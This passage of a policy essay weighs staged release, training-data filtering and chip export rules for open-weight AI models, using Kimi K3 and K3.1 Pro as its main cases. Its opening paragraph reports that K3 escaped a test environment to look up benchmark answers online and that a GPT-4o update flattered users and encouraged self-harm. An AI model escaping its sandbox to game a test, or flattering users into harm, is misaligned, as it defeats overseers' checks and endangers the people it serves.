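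The four days between the assessment and the deadline also left little time to reconsider. In August K3 drew more scrutiny because it had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). By then anyone could have a copy. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company couldn't have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month.

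A longer first stage of several months would probably have caught the August problem, but lawful users would have had to wait. Some developers might add a middle tier and give the weights to approved researchers. Meta tried that with its first LLaMA model, and somebody leaked the weights. Letting researchers work on the developer's own machines is safer, but they can study less that way and the developer can watch what they do.

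Withholding a model's weights keeps the public from stripping out its safeguards, unless someone steals or leaks the weights. A developer could withhold only its largest models and keep publishing small ones, which are the only ones many hospitals and hobbyists can run.

### What Moonshot filtered from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October 2026, it promised the weights by November 4 and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to avoid raising the limit of what open models can do. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls this explanation frank and unusual for a product launch.

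The filtering had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. The new model solved 90.5 percent without the filtering and 81 percent with it. The filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one but kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so anyone who wanted somewhat more hacking ability than the filtered model offered could use that instead.

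This is a weak test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training. Filtering the additional data couldn't remove what K3 had already learned, and a model that gets much better at programming will probably get better at attacking programs too. A developer that wanted an open model to be bad at hacking would have to filter the training data from the beginning, which might make the model worse at programming. Few companies would accept that while their rivals sell models that program well.

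### The argument against restricting open models

Supporters of open weights say that restrictions would damage security, competition and research. On security, they can point to Kimi K3, which repaired 15 flaws, according to The News International's *China's Kimi K3 fixes 15 security bugs, challenging US AI guardrails* (2026). A company that runs the model on its own machines can look for weaknesses without showing its code to anyone or convincing a provider that it is a defender. We can't tell from 15 repairs whether K3 will help defenders more than attackers, and a repaired flaw protects people only after they install the repair. Still, a rule that kept such models from everybody would leave small defenders worse off than large ones, who can usually get special access to closed models.

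The competition argument is that few organizations can train a leading model, so if developers stop publishing theirs, everyone else has to accept a handful of companies' prices and rules. Customers can also lose access suddenly, as they did worldwide when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, whereas nobody can switch off a downloaded model. Of the three arguments, this is the most persuasive for ordinary businesses, but the permanence that makes it persuasive also makes models stripped of their safeguards a problem.

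Researchers need open weights to examine how models work and how their safeguards fail. Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues used an open Llama model to write the list of terms for their filter. If developers had released no weights, researchers would probably have fewer ideas for making open models safer. Closed models would be worse too, because their developers often adopt techniques first developed on open ones.

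All three arguments are strong objections to withholding every capable model, but weak objections to a few months' delay or a published removability test, which takes nothing away from users. Against filtering, their strength is somewhere in between. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one document in twelve, much of it presumably harmless, and a biology student might notice the loss. But most businesses don't need a model that knows how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The case for filtering out that knowledge is much better than the case for filtering out hacking, where lawful users would lose more and harmful knowledge is harder to separate from the rest.

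### Fewer new models to strip

The supply of open models may slow for reasons mostly unrelated to safeguards. Chinese companies have been training models on American chips in rented data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that provides Chinese firms with computing power above a set limit. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

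The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot, who say the company now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and the US chip curbs could push the release into 2027. Part of that delay is due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two pressures as a sudden threat to how these companies work.

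If Moonshot slowed to one major release a year, volunteers would get two new flagship models from it in two years instead of four. Each model they stripped of safeguards would stay among the best available for longer, but it would fall further behind the closed models that defenders use. That wider gap should help against hacking, but not against crimes for which an older model is good enough.

Major releases are also a poor measure of how fast open models become dangerous. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and came out three months later, but it scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's hacking test. Z.ai also built GLM-5.4, released in November, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says it performs as well as models three or four times that size. Chinese developers could keep improving models this way while they wait for chips to train new ones.

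They are also looking for ways around both restrictions. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly opened a data center that runs on Chinese chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls, because a company can build some of a rival's abilities more cheaply by training on its answers.

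The rule should hardly affect small models. Without exceeding the limit, 750 H100s could train the eight-billion-parameter model described earlier in about four weeks, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Many stripped models are that size or smaller, and many of the originals come from American and European developers, whom the rule doesn't target.

The rule is therefore most likely to delay the largest Chinese models, which few volunteers can run at home. Those models are also the most likely to reach a dangerous new ability first, so the delay could be useful if developers and governments spent it testing them. But a company that filters its training data and publishes tests of how easily its safeguards can be removed faces the same limit on chips as a company that does neither. A company that has fallen behind schedule may also be less willing to spend extra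 months testing.
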